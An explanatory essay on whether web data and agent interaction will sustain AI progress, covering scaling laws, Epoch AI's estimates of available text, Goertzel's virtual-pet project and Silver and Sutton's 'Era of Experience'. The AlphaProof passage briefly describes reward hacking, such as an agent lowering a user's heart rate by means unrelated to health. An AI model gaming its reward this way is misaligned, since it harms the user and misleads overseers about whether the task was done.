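# Data access and multi-agent interaction as drivers of future AI learning

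## The forecast and the ideas it rests on

For about two decades, researchers have forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will keep improving because the web keeps supplying more data to learn from. Some also forecast that AI systems will learn by interacting with people and with one another in virtual environments.

The forecast is hard to judge without knowing how the two kinds of learning behind it work and what each uses up. Learning from data requires a record of things people have already written or done, while learning from interaction requires somewhere to act and a way to tell whether the action went well.

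### Learning from a record

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that software has split into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a fixed body of text. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", the model reads as far as "is" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Its error, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to "Paris". The loss is zero if p is 1 and very large if p is close to 0. The training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to raise p slightly, then moves on to the next token. Ordinary web pages can be used for pretraining because the text already contains the correct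 next token, so nobody has to label it.

A simple formula gives the cost. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens,

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training. The six comes from counting. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which makes four more.

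A developer with a fixed C therefore faces a choice between a large model that reads little and a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), then at the AI company DeepMind, looked for the best split in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss with an equation of this form:

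L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, since nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Because the two exponents are fairly close, a given amount of compute lowers the loss most when N and D grow at roughly the same rate. The resulting rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on most tasks with about the same training compute. Gopher was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

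Substituting D = 20N into the formula for training compute gives C = 120N². The compute-optimal amount of text for a given budget is then D = 20 × √(C/120), so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP calls for a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on some 18 trillion tokens. Estimates put the stock of public human text in the hundreds of trillions of tokens. Developers often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. This takes them well past 20 tokens per parameter and further increases the demand for text. A forecast of steady progress from larger training runs of this kind therefore also assumes that enough text will be available.

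### Learning by acting

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from scores on its own actions instead of by copying text. The system, usually called an agent, tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. The environment determines which actions the agent can take and what effects they have. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives the score, also called the reward. For an agent that writes software, the environment might be a computer with a half-finished program on it, and the grader might be a set of tests that returns 1 if the completed program passes and 0 if it doesn't.

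The two kinds of learning use nearly the same arithmetic. In pretraining, each step moves the parameters in the direction that raises log p(next token), where the token comes from the human text. In the simplest form of RL, each step moves them in the direction that raises R × log p(action), where the action comes from the agent itself and R is the score that followed. R weights each action by how good it was.

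An RL agent generates its own data, so the data can't run out the way a fixed collection of text can, and it can include things no person has ever done. But RL provides much less feedback than pretraining, which supplies a correct answer at every token. An agent may produce thousands of tokens and receive a single score. If it never succeeds, every score is zero and this simple method has nothing to reinforce. An untrained network that outputs random characters, for example, will not produce a working program. RL for language models has therefore mostly started from a model that pretraining had already made fairly competent.

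The environment can also contain people or other learning agents. Their behavior is then part of what the agent has to cope with, so learning from the world becomes hard to separate from learning from others. The forecasts about virtual worlds depend heavily on this.

### The forecast about data

The best-known early argument for the data half of the forecast is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a short essay by three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira. It argues that machines had done well at speech recognition and translation, but badly at apparently easier language tasks such as sorting documents by topic, because of the data available rather than the difficulty of the tasks. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, so examples of exactly what engineers wanted to automate already existed. For other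 tasks, somebody had to pay experts to produce the examples.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argues that the size of a dataset matters more than its tidiness. Linguists had long worked with the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection of about a million English words. In 2006 Google released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages, full of misspellings and broken sentences. The paper argues that being a million times larger more than made up for these flaws. It also describes a program that fills holes in photographs with matching patches from other photographs. The program worked poorly when it had thousands of photographs to search, but the same algorithm worked well once it had millions. The paper concludes that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and that researchers should prefer methods that can learn from unlabelled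 data, because there is so much more of it.

This advice has aged very well. Pretraining learns from unlabelled text, and Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words, which is close to the size of the collection Google had counted in 2006. The models are no longer simple, though their training objective is. But the essay is about how to use data one already has, and it contains no forecast of how fast the supply will grow.

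Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI may well follow. They listed massive datasets among the developments that could speed up progress. Citing Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, they attributed the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation to large collections of human-transcribed and human-translated words, more than to faster hardware or cleverer hand-written algorithms. They expected datasets to grow greatly over the following decades, citing the density of magnetic disks, which by a common rule of thumb doubled about every 18 months.

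Disk density that doubles every 18 months grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years, which would be more than enough for the tenfold increase in text that a hundredfold increase in compute requires. But disk density measures how much data people can store, not how much they write. Videos, sensor logs and duplicate copies also fill disks, while the number of people writing, and the hours they have for it, grow slowly. In 2012 this hardly mattered, because the web held far more text than any model could use. It began to matter a great deal once training runs read trillions of tokens.

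The data forecast also rested on two conditions that needed little defense when these two works appeared. One was that researchers could keep collecting web text at little cost and without much legal trouble. The other was that people had written that text. In 2009 no machine could produce long passages of passable prose, so a page of fluent English was good evidence of a human author, and the record of human language grew with the web.

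### Pets in Second Life

The forecast about virtual worlds goes back at least to September 2007, when Ben Goertzel, chief executive of a small company named Novamente, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco meeting on the prospect of smarter-than-human machines. According to UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), a blog report with an interview, he presented virtual worlds as the "golden path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a program that can achieve many kinds of difficult goals in many settings. The obvious candidate was Second Life, an online world that Linden Lab had opened in 2003, where users move about as animated figures, talk, trade and build things.

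Goertzel started from the observation that narrow systems couldn't apply what they had learned to other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play checkers. Goertzel thought that an AI would need a body and a setting open enough to demand flexibility, and that most computer games were too narrow for this. Robots were expensive and slow to work with, whereas a body in a virtual world cost almost nothing. *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of his case from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes the same point about sensors and motors, and adds that a shared virtual world would let many AI researchers collaborate.

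The most original part of the argument was that if a company released virtual pets or babies, a huge number of people would teach them by playing with them. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report on the Summit for the magazine *Reason*, describes the plan as one of AI babies or pets that Second Life's residents would want to play with and teach. Sam Adams of IBM told the same meeting about a similar project, Joshua Blue, which aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old and placed its program in a virtual environment to learn. Goertzel also thought the teaching might pay for itself. He suggested to UgoTrade that owners could buy knowledge for their agents in small payments, or pay tuition to send a virtual baby to school.

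He acknowledged that the virtual worlds of the day had poor physics and almost no chemistry or biology, and he suspected that these gaps had helped to stall earlier experiments with artificial life. But the worlds did have people in them, which he thought mattered more for AGI. In the longer run he imagined human players and many young AIs learning in the same simulated world. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues have since made a general argument of this kind for what they call a "social path" to human-like AI.

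Novamente did begin work on the pets. About a week after the Summit, it announced a partnership with the Electric Sheep Company to bring AI agents into online worlds, and Digital Trends' *AIs May Call Virtual Worlds Home* raised the prospect of users owning AI-powered companions. By the following March, Novamente had a demonstration of a virtual pet. The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008), which condenses a *New Scientist* report, reports that the company planned to release the pets to users of worlds like Second Life later that year.

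*A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes the system the programmers built, PetBrain, which controlled a dog, mainly in a virtual world named Multiverse. The dog could learn some behaviour by imitation and reinforcement, follow simple commands in English, and answer simple questions about what it had perceived. To answer "What is next to the tree?", the program used a parser to turn the sentence into grammatical relations, and hand-written rules to turn those into a more abstract description. It then replaced words such as "ball" with the particular ball in view, searched its memory for a match, and turned the match into an English sentence, "The red ball is next to the tree." If the search succeeded but the program couldn't produce a sentence, the dog replied that it knew the answer but didn't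 know how to say it.

Having a body gave PetBrain a small but real advantage. When a user told the dog that they could see a tree and a ball, and then said "Grab it", a standard method for working out what "it" refers to ranked the tree first. PetBrain checked the candidates against its knowledge of the world, ruled out the tree because nobody can grab one, and fetched the ball. This is a fair demonstration that perception can resolve what grammar leaves ambiguous. But programmers wrote the rules for turning English into meanings and meanings back into English. They described the rules for producing English as a stopgap, and said a more powerful system would have to learn such rules from experience. They also said that PetBrain was not AGI at a human or even an animal level.

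The release seems never to have come close to its planned scale. In 2009 Goertzel spoke again at the Singularity Summit and was still showing a dog in a simulated world. The New Atlantis (2009), in unsympathetic live coverage of the talk, reported that the two women playing with the dog on screen were Brazilian programmers, and that he ended by saying the effort needed money and C++ programmers. In a talk three years earlier, he had said a "positive singularity" was ten years away if people really tried. In 2009 he said seven, which again implied 2016, and that year passed without one.

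In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) make modest claims for the Novamente system, crediting it with research papers and "limited practical deployments", especially in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 the company made large parts of the code public under the name OpenCog. Developers then found it hard to scale and hard to use, and when two of them connected it to a modern neural-network library, OpenCog ran much more slowly than the library. The team eventually decided to rebuild it almost from scratch. The OpenCog project's page now lists a "virtual dog playing fetch" among its past side projects.

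Goertzel's timetable was wrong. His idea that a crowd of ordinary users could teach an AI is harder to judge, because the crowd never formed. In 2007 Linden Lab's planners were talking, hypothetically, about two billion accounts and 50 to 100 million people online, but Second Life levelled off at around a million regular users. Even a large crowd would probably have done little to improve PetBrain. The dog's language generator reused sentences it had heard, but it also depended on rules that only a programmer could change, however much people talked to it. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued against this sort of hand-built knowledge in the year of the second Summit talk. Learning from a crowd requires a method that can absorb what people teach, and in 2007 nobody had one that could do so for open-ended language.

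The idea has outlasted the project. Goertzel's (2022) mailing-list post, *Neural-symbolic approach to exploratory learning in MInecraft*, presented new experiments in the block-building game Minecraft as distant descendants of his group's earlier work in virtual worlds, with AI tools that now worked far better. He added that researchers in deep RL (RL with large neural networks) still hadn't solved the problems his group had been working on back then. In 2025 The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, interviewed Robert Yang about a separate project that put 1,000 simulated agents in Minecraft and observed what they did together. His talk on it had left some listeners with the serious impression that this could be a route to AGI. That impression doesn't show that the agents learned anything from interacting, since agents can behave interestingly in a group without learning from it.

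### The forecast about experience

The most influential recent version of the forecast is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. They predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own interaction with the world, and that data from this interaction would come to dwarf the human data used so far.

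They give two independent reasons for thinking that human data won't be enough. The first is that most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong system have already been used in training or soon will be. The second is that human data doesn't contain theorems, technologies and scientific results that people don't yet know, so a system that only imitates that data will have trouble finding them.

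Counting tokens can test the argument about supply, but Silver and Sutton don't count them. They write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" but cite no evidence. The argument from imitation would hold even if text were unlimited, but it is easy to overstate. A model that learns from millions of people may pool knowledge that no single person has, and some discoveries come from combining two published facts. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "likely" can't reach superhuman ability across many important subjects.

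In their view, synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces on purpose, doesn't solve the problem if the procedure that makes it stays the same, because a stronger agent would soon outgrow it. They want a source of data that improves as the agent does. Interaction is such a source, at least in principle, because a more capable agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reaches.

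Experience in their sense has four features, the first of which is continuity. A chatbot typically handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing over to the next, whereas an experiential agent would have one long stream of experience, adapting and pursuing goals over months or years. Their examples include a health assistant that uses a wearable device to follow a person's sleep, activity and diet, and a language tutor that adjusts its methods as the student improves.

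Second, the agent would act on the world and observe it directly, instead of only exchanging text with a user. It might run code, operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard a person uses, or control a telescope or a laboratory robot.

Most of the argument depends on the third feature, the source of the reward. Much training of language models relies on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed answer before anyone has tried it. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences instead. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake and can report how it tasted, rather than from a cook who rates the recipe on paper. Exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a simulated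 material could also serve as rewards.

Fourth, the agent would plan and reason about its own experience, and not only in the way humans do. It could build a world model, which predicts the consequences of each possible action, and use it to plan. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained to reason like people of a thousand years ago would have reasoned about physics in religious terms. Humans corrected such errors by running experiments, and an AI would have to do the same.

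Their main evidence that this has already begun is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof shows that the method can work, but under unusually favorable conditions. It interacted with a formal proving system, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. This system could grade proofs quickly and with little computation, and it was almost impossible to fool. Few activities have a grader like that. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate may find ways to do it that have little to do with health. This is called reward hacking, earning a high score without doing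 what the task was meant to require. Silver and Sutton recognize the problem and sketch a solution in which the reward is itself a neural network. The network would select and combine measurements according to the user's stated goal, and adjust when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning without people. The design is reasonable, but it relies on the user to notice that something has gone wrong.

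They also acknowledge that RL has raised hopes like these before. In what they call the era of simulation, RL agents mastered backgammon, chess, Go and several video games, often through self-play, which means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. Those agents did not progress from closed problems with exact rules to open-ended ones, and the field largely turned to models trained on human text, which were far more general. Silver and Sutton expect that agents able to use computers and other tools will now combine the generality of those models with the ability of RL agents to discover things for themselves. Whether skill gained in one environment carries over to the next is therefore as open a question for them as it was for Goertzel, who had begun with a chess computer that couldn't play checkers.

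People still have a role in the AI's learning. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that human interaction is part of that experience. Goertzel planned for people to fill the young AI's mind with what they knew, whereas in Silver and Sutton's 2025 version people mostly set goals and report results, and the agent finds out the rest for itself.

The larger change concerns the data supply. Muehlhauser and Salamon expected datasets to keep growing, and Goertzel's virtual pets would have added a new stream of human teaching to a web that was growing anyway. Silver and Sutton assume instead that human data is running short and that interaction has to replace it as the main source of improvement. The forecast is therefore less unified than it looks. If text turns out to be plentiful, the older version becomes more plausible and the newer one less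 urgent. If text runs out, progress depends on whether interaction can replace it, and growth of the web will no longer make up for disappointing results from interaction.

### Eight premises

Each version of the forecast combines several claims. Together, the two versions depend on the following eight, some of which could be true even if others are false.

1. The supply of usable human text grows as fast as training needs it to, or developers can stretch what there is by using it more than once.
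2. Developers may lawfully use that text, at a price they can afford.
3. The growing amount of machine-written text does not spoil the data for the models that train on it.
4. When people use AI systems, their use yields feedback worth learning from.
5. Developers can make good environments, with graders that are hard to fool, in large numbers.
6. Other agents in an environment keep posing new and harder problems, so that learning does not stall.
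7. What an agent learns in such environments transfers, which means that it improves performance on tasks other than those trained on.
8. Data, more than compute or better algorithms, sets the pace of progress in AI.

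## How much human text exists and how fast training uses it

The first of the eight premises is that usable human text grows as fast as training requires, or that developers can get more training out of the existing text. Published figures for the supply range from about ten trillion tokens to more than a hundred quadrillion, largely because they count different things. The broadest count covers everything people have ever written, most of which is in private messages, on paper or deleted. The indexed public web, the part that search engines list, is much smaller. Only some of it is good enough to train on after developers remove spam, menus and duplicate pages. Developers can train on this good text several times, and the effective stock is the amount of new text that would teach a model as much. It is therefore larger than the good text itself.

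The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues published the first set in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues heavily revised it in a 2024 paper with the same title.

### From the web to 300 trillion tokens

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users had written about 2 quadrillion words, or 2.5 quadrillion tokens. They assumed that each user produces between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year and added up the years, so the true number could easily be three times larger or smaller. Including recorded speech, such as phone calls and video meetings, raised their estimate to 146 quadrillion words. They put little trust in such theoretical totals, and guessed that a single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion words.

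The 2024 estimate starts from the web instead. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so the researchers inferred it from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Any single word gives a noisy answer, so they repeated this with 100 words, from very common to rare. The median was 250 billion pages and the mean 330 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

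The method has some weak points. Google gives roughly twice as many results through its programming interface, which the researchers used, as on its ordinary search page. The sample may also overrepresent English, which makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but 20% of the whole web according to one survey. Correcting for that could raise the estimate by a factor of up to 2.25.

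Converting page counts to tokens requires an estimate of tokens per page. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 5.84 tebibytes of compressed text from 2.14 billion pages, or about 3,000 bytes a page. If compression shrinks text to 40% of its size, a page holds about 7,500 bytes. That is roughly 1,700 tokens at 4.4 characters per token, the ratio Villalobos and colleagues found in a sample of web pages. Multiplying by the median and mean page counts gives 425 and 560 trillion tokens, so the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion.

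The quality filter removes most of this. How much it removes depends on which text is useful for training, and developers' views on that have changed. They used to treat books, scientific papers and encyclopedias as high-quality text and the open web as filler. Later experiments showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on such curated collections, so the 2024 revision counts much more of the web as usable.

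In the last step, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the usable text by two to five, because a model can train on the same text a few times with little loss in performance. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Dividing the 300 trillion by the same factor leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, between an eighth and a third of the indexed web.

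### How fast the supply grows

Villalobos and colleagues modelled the text people add to the web each year as the product of the world's population, the share of people who use the internet, and a constant amount of text per user. The share of users follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as the remaining people come online. After that, people add a similar amount of text each year, so the total grows roughly linearly. In the 2022 version of the model, the stock's growth slows from about 7% a year to 1% by 2100.

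The model fitted monthly counts of Reddit posts better than a plain exponential, which missed the slowdown, or a plain S-curve, which levelled off completely. This is mild support, since it comes from one site. The assumption that text per user stays constant also has little justification beyond convenience.

The estimated size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for about a decade. The web has almost certainly grown in that time, since the number of internet users and the number of Wikipedia pages have both grown by 2 or 3% a year. One explanation is that pages disappear about as fast as people add them. Studies of dead links mostly find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year, although some of the content moves to a new address. Google may also be keeping its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. The estimates may also miss growth outside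 the West, where most new internet users live.

Common Crawl gives a more direct view because it publishes a crawl every month and reports how many addresses it had never visited before. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages, including 747 million new addresses. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages and 479 million new addresses. The October 2026 crawl covered 2.16 billion pages, fewer than a year earlier.

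At those rates, the archive gains six to nine billion addresses a year. It held 75 billion when Villalobos and colleagues made their 2024 estimate, so it is growing by roughly 10% a year, and that percentage falls as the archive gets larger. At 1,700 tokens a page, the new pages add 10 to 15 trillion tokens a year. If the same fraction passes the quality filter as before, one to five trillion of those are worth training on, or fewer if some of the new addresses lead to old text.

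The web could be growing even if the size of Common Crawl's crawls stays flat. Common Crawl describes each crawl as a sample, whose size depends on the addresses it starts from, how often it revisits old pages and whether the crawler runs smoothly. Some sites also block its crawler, and some of the pages it collects are machine-generated. Still, these numbers don't suggest that the supply of text doubles every year.

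### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text in two ways. One extends the historical growth in the size of training datasets. The other starts from the projected growth of training compute and calculates how much text a compute-optimal model would need. They included the second because the historical trend, if extended, can exceed what anyone could afford to train on. Combining the two, they gave an 80% chance that a model would use the entire effective stock between 2026 and 2032. On the compute-optimal path, using the whole stock would take a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028.

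A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. Compute-optimal data grows with the square root of compute, so it grows by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. The largest openly described datasets of early 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. To reach 300 trillion they must grow twentyfold, and

log 20 / log √5 ≈ 3.7 years,

which from April 2024 leads to about the beginning of 2028.

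The date depends little on the size of the stock. The same calculation gives 2.4 years for a stock of 100 trillion tokens and 5.2 years for 1,000 trillion, so a tenfold error in the estimate of how much text exists moves the date by less than three years. By contrast, a stock that grows 7% a year takes a decade to double.

The growth of compute matters more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate, compute-optimal data would grow only 1.6 times a year and reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2030. Chip sales are an imperfect guide to the largest training runs, because a developer can give one run a larger share of its chips or let it run longer, but they suggest that the fivefold assumption is on the high side.

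Overtraining pushes the other way. A developer who trains on r tokens per parameter has N = D/r, so the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, becomes C ≈ 6D²/r, and

D ≈ √(rC/6).

Fivefold overtraining raises r from 20 to 100. For the same compute, it takes √5 times as much text, or exactly one year of growth in the example above. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much, or nearly three years of growth. These shifts match the dates Villalobos and colleagues gave for full use of the text, which were by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with hundredfold.

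A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company may choose to overtrain one, using more training tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. In a simplified economic model of revenue and cost, a profit-maximizing company might overtrain by up to a factor of 100, depending on how demand responds to quality. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about 214 training tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the compute-optimal number.

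Models could keep improving for a time after training has used the full stock of text. In the equation for loss, the term B/D^β stays constant when the amount of text is fixed, but a developer can still shrink A/N^α by making the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. After that the gains level off, because a larger model does not reduce B/D^β.

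### How the forecasts have done

Accounts of the 2022 forecast give different dates, partly because the paper itself gives several. Its abstract says that high-quality language data would run out soon, "likely before 2026". Its key findings give a range of 2023 to 2027, and the medians of its two projections both fall in 2024. When Epoch AI looked back on the forecast in 2024, it used the median. These dates apply only to high-quality text. For the much larger stock of ordinary text, the paper gave medians of 2032 and 2040.

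In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary for Epoch AI's website, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They got that number by polling some of their colleagues.

The forecast of high-quality text turned out to be wrong. The researchers found that books, papers and code made up perhaps 30 to 50% of leading datasets at the time, then estimated how much of each existed. For example, up to 170 million scientific papers at 6,000 words each come to about a trillion words, and 10 to 30 million digital books at 100,000 words each come to one to three trillion. Scaling up from these estimates gave about 9 trillion words of high-quality data, or 11 trillion tokens, and the upper end of the interval was 17 trillion words.

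Datasets reached that supposed ceiling almost exactly when projected. Llama 3 had 15 trillion training tokens, or about 12 trillion words, in April 2024. Datasets then kept growing past the ceiling. The projection of demand was good, but the estimate of supply was based on a fixed 2022 mix of sources. Developers who ran short of books could use more web pages.

The 2024 revision dropped that assumption. Counting carefully filtered web text raised the estimate of high-quality data fivefold, and allowing for reuse raised it another two to five times. Together, these changes multiply the old estimate by 10 to 25, which explains most of its increase from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in under two years. Very little of the increase came from people writing more. The two changes also moved the expected date from 2024 to 2028.

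The revised forecast is harder to judge, because its window opened only in 2026. The best public evidence is a table of training datasets from Epoch AI, which runs to August 2025. The largest entries for well-documented models are these:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
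| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

The largest training dataset grew by a factor of 2.4 in a year, from Llama 3 to Qwen3. That is close to the factor of 2.2 that fivefold growth in compute would imply, and well below the 3.7 per year that Epoch AI reports as the longer trend for language models. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would have grown to 300 trillion by the summer of 2026.

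Epoch AI's table also contains one much larger number, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, and the larger number looks more like an estimate derived from training compute than a figure OpenAI disclosed. If the 150 trillion figure is correct, demand has already reached the lower end of the interval for the effective stock.

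Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens equal 12% of 300 trillion, or 24% to 60% of the 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. If most of Qwen3's text was distinct, the 12% figure understates how much of the supply it used. The disclosed totals can include repeated passages and text written by models, and Llama 4's total covers images as well as text, so they are best read as upper limits on the distinct human text in each dataset.

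No developer disclosed training on anywhere near 300 trillion tokens in 2025, when hundredfold overtraining was projected to use up the stock. Some developers did overtrain about that heavily. Alibaba overtrained Qwen3-235B by a factor of about 80, counting only the roughly 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters that are used on any one token. Training compute depends on that smaller number, and the model took less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Using 300 trillion tokens at the same degree of overtraining would have taken about 70 times as much compute.

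Very small models can exceed the compute-optimal amount of training data by much larger factors without using up additional text. *Common Corpus* (2025) gives the example of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the compute-optimal amount. Alibaba had already assembled a dataset of that size for its larger models, so training the small one on it took computing time but required very little new data.

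The missing entries are a more serious problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not disclose how much data they used to pretrain Claude, Gemini and the flagship GPT models, and Epoch AI's table has no row for Claude or Gemini. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives only a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, and Qwen3's dataset is larger than that. Public information therefore doesn't rule out that one of these companies has come much closer to the limit than Alibaba did.

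### Images, video and private messages

Besides human text, there are very large stores of other data, such as images. To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as about 30 tokens. This is the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate. The low one comes from an earlier study, which found that an image carries at least as much information as about three tokens of text. The high one comes from the programs that prepare images for a model, which often turn each image into hundreds of tokens. People take about two trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photographs come to several hundred trillion tokens, about the same order of magnitude as the text on the indexed web.

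This conversion from images to tokens is very rough. At three tokens per image, the stock would be a tenth as large, and at 300 it would be ten times as large. The estimate also counts every photograph taken, including those that never leave the owner's phone. Even a correct measure of the information in a photograph wouldn't show how much it improves a model's reasoning or knowledge of law. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to separate good image data from bad.

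The paper treats each second of video as one independent image, again worth 30 tokens. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video a minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. The paper's estimate for ten years of uploads is 100 trillion tokens, but multiplying its own inputs gives about 280 trillion. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives the total for all video. The paper's estimate of that total is about a quadrillion tokens, but its inputs give closer to four quadrillion.

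The video-to-token conversion is probably generous, because one second of a video usually looks much like the next. Much of what a model could learn from a lecture or an interview may be in the words, and speech supplies at most four or five tokens a second, so counting only the words would cut the estimate by a factor of six or more. On the other hand, video is easy to make. The world produced seven billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would generate about a thousand times the existing stock of video, though most of it would presumably show little of interest.

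Private text is closer to what language models already use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text closed platforms hold by dividing the total for each of a few large platforms by its share of web traffic. Facebook's users had written about 100 trillion tokens, which scales up to 3,000 trillion for all such platforms. The same calculation for Reddit, a public site used as a check, gives only 140 trillion. The researchers settled on about 760 trillion and warned that this estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten.

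In 2020 Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day. A study of WhatsApp, one of those apps, found that messages averaged 5.66 words, which the paper converts to 4.5 tokens, for a total of 165 trillion tokens a year. The paper seems to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token where it should have divided. Dividing gives about seven tokens per message and nearly 260 trillion a year. Email could supply another 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of all emails are unique and those average 50 words.

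A developer would have trouble obtaining most private messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so even Meta can't ordinarily read them, and rival companies hold the rest and have little reason to share it. A model trained on private messages might also reveal them to strangers, a risk that Villalobos and colleagues thought could outweigh the benefit. Nobody has shown that billions of short replies are as useful for training as the same number of tokens from web pages. Even if they were, doubling the stock of text would delay full use by only about ten months at the growth rate in the worked example.

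## What a repeated token is worth

If people don't write new text fast enough, developers can train on the existing text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues assumed such repetition when they estimated the effective stock of text at 300 trillion tokens. Whether they were right depends on how much a model learns from a passage it has already been trained on.

### The discount on each pass

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, offers a way to measure this, because its last term is the error that comes from having read too few tokens. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' results on C4, a public collection of web text, and got

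L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^(−0.353), or 0.78, a reduction of about 22%. At 100 billion tokens the term is about 0.195, so a doubling lowers the loss by 0.042. At a trillion tokens a doubling lowers the loss by only 0.019.

The formula assumes that every token is new. To extend it to repeated text, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with the effective data D′, the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much. They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. With U unique tokens and R extra passes,

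D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

If δ is small and R* stands for (1 − δ)/δ, this sum is approximately

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

As R grows, the exponential approaches zero and D′ approaches U(1 + R*). Repetition can therefore increase D′ by at most R* times the size of the original dataset.

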